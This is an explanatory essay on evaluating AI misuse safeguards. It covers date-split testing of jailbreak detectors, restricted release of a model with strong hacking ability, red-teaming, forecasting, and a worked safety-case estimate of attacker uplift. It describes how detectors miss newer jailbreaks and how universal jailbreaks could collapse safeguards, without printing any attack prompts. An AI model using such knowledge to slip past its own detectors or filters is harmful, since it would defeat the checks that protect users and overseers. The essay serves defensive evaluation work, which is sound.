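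The Android study suggests three precautions. Developers should keep the later cases out of the training data for the model and its filters. Harmful and harmless requests should come from the same months, or a filter may score well just by recognising newer topics. Testers should report separately how many harmful requests succeed and how many harmless ones the system blocks, so that the mix of requests doesn't distort the result.

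With AI misuse, the gap will look too large if the later cases come from people who successfully misused the model under test, because its safeguards had already failed in those cases. Testers could avoid this by including refused attempts and cases from other companies' models. The gap might also look too small, because an old model may seem to handle a new kind of attack safely only because it isn't capable of helping. Testers therefore need to count refusals separately from failed attempts to help. The later cases also include only misuse that somebody caught.

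The closest published example appears to be a study of filters that detect jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

That is a 27-fold increase in missed attacks, but the old detector was still catching more than 94% of all attacks. Most attackers were evidently using variations on methods that others had already tried. The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. This reduced the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3% when it was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless requests.

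This kind of retraining works only when attacks change gradually, because a detector can't learn from an attack it doesn't recognise. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that tests what a suspected jailbreak does by combining it with requests known to be harmful and checking whether a model complies. This system missed more jailbreaks overall than the first (4.1%, while flagging 1% of harmless requests) but caught some unfamiliar ones that the first had missed.

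The study covers only single messages written by people who weren't trying to evade the detector, and models and attackers have changed greatly since 2023. It also tests a filter, not a new model before release. Still, it shows that a date-split test is practical when the records have dates. A developer has better records than these researchers, who had to estimate the popularity of many jailbreaks from votes on a website.

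### Testing abilities before anyone misuses them

A date-split test shows how poorly last year's tests work on newer kinds of misuse. To learn how a new model could be misused before anyone misuses it, developers need evidence that doesn't come from past cases.

Capability evaluations provide some evidence about what attackers not yet seen could do. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. According to Guru and colleagues, the model could find and exploit software flaws nearly as well as the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

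Anthropic did all this without waiting for a case of misuse. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's jump in ability to exploit flaws was real and about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

A capability evaluation shows what a model can do, but not whether anyone will use it that way. It also covers only the abilities that testers thought to measure. Restricting a model makes honest users wait, and if no misuse follows, the developer can't easily tell whether the restriction prevented an attack or nobody was planning one. The near-absence of Fable and Mythos cases from the September report fits both explanations.

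Open-ended red-teaming can find abilities and weaknesses that no benchmark covers. Experts get a broad goal and choose their own methods, so they can pursue anything odd they notice, as a real attacker would. But they tend to think of attacks that suit their own skills, a bias that Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring. It's also hard to compare one model's results with another's, because each expert tries different things.

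A red team is also far smaller than the public. Suppose a weakness takes an average of 10,000 hours of searching to find. Twenty experts who each spend 100 hours searching have about an 18% chance of finding it before release. If 100,000 users then spend an hour each looking, somebody will almost certainly find it.

### Forecasts and threats that never come

Forecasters can help testers decide which untried kinds of misuse deserve attention. In June 2026, for example, Guru and colleagues predicted that the software attackers build around a model would matter more and more, and that attacks would become far more autonomous. In September, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the operations it described.

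The prediction's apparent success is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because Anthropic both made the prediction and reported the outcome, and some of the September operations had taken place before June. A better forecast would name an event, a date and a probability, such as a 30% chance that a criminal group will run an extortion campaign without human help by next June. Someone outside the company could then score it. Even careful forecasters will struggle with very new kinds of misuse, because they have few similar events to learn from.

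The main objection to testing far beyond observed misuse is that most of the specific threats forecasters propose will probably never happen. Wells started the WildList because there were thousands of computer viruses that hardly anyone would encounter. An AI developer that tried to test for every imaginable crime would have less time to test for the fraud and malware that people already use AI to produce.

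Some wasted effort is worth accepting, though. If a developer prepares for 20 threats, each with an independent 10% chance of appearing in the next year, it should expect about 18 of them not to appear, but there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Whether the preparation is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how much harm it could prevent. A developer can easily justify a cheap test for an unlikely catastrophe, but it needs better evidence that somebody will attempt a minor fraud before paying for an expensive simulation of it.

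### Estimating an attacker's effort

All these kinds of evidence can go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They estimate how much effort the safeguards add to an attack, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting exactly which trick an attacker will use.

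Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get answers while the developer records how long each answer takes to get. The team's members should be more capable than the novices they stand in for, be paid well for succeeding, and have no financial interest in the company. The developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the team's attempts beyond its normal process for fixing weaknesses, or the safeguards may become good only at stopping that team.

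The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce that chance by making it take longer to get the same help. To calculate the uplift, which is the risk the model adds, the developer estimates the risk with the model and its safeguards in place and subtracts the risk if the model didn't exist.

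Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack. With an unprotected model, 40 of them keep going for 30 days, which gives each a 10% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is four. Suppose also that getting around the safeguards adds 60 days, so attackers need 90 days to reach the same 10% chance, and only four of them last that long. The expected number then falls to 0.4. If 0.1 attacks a year would succeed without the model, the safeguards reduce the model's uplift from 3.9 successful attacks a year to 0.3.

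The estimate could become badly wrong if someone publishes a jailbreak that works for any request. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and to look for new methods on social media and black markets, as real attackers would. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely, so a developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would have acted in time. That result depends on the numbers they chose, and it doesn't show that a developer could stop attacks that take only a few days.

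The method is also difficult to apply when there are many routes to harm, because no short list of requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the easiest or most innocent-looking routes. If the red team can't get help with those, attackers probably can't get help with the others. They acknowledge that their model is simple and its inputs are very uncertain. A developer can allow for this uncertainty by choosing pessimistic numbers, but doing so for every input may keep raising alarms about models that are safe enough.

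For attackers not yet seen, the most doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same each year. A stronger model could make new misuse worthwhile, and then more people would try. If the model in the example attracted 1,000 novices instead of 100, and the same proportion of them persisted, four attacks a year would succeed despite the safeguards. The uplift would be 3.9, the same as for an unprotected model with 100 novices. A developer can't know the number of attempts before release, but it can repeat the calculation with several values to see how large an increase its safeguards could withstand. After release, its investigators can count the attempts they detect, including those the model refused, and check whether the number is approaching that limit.
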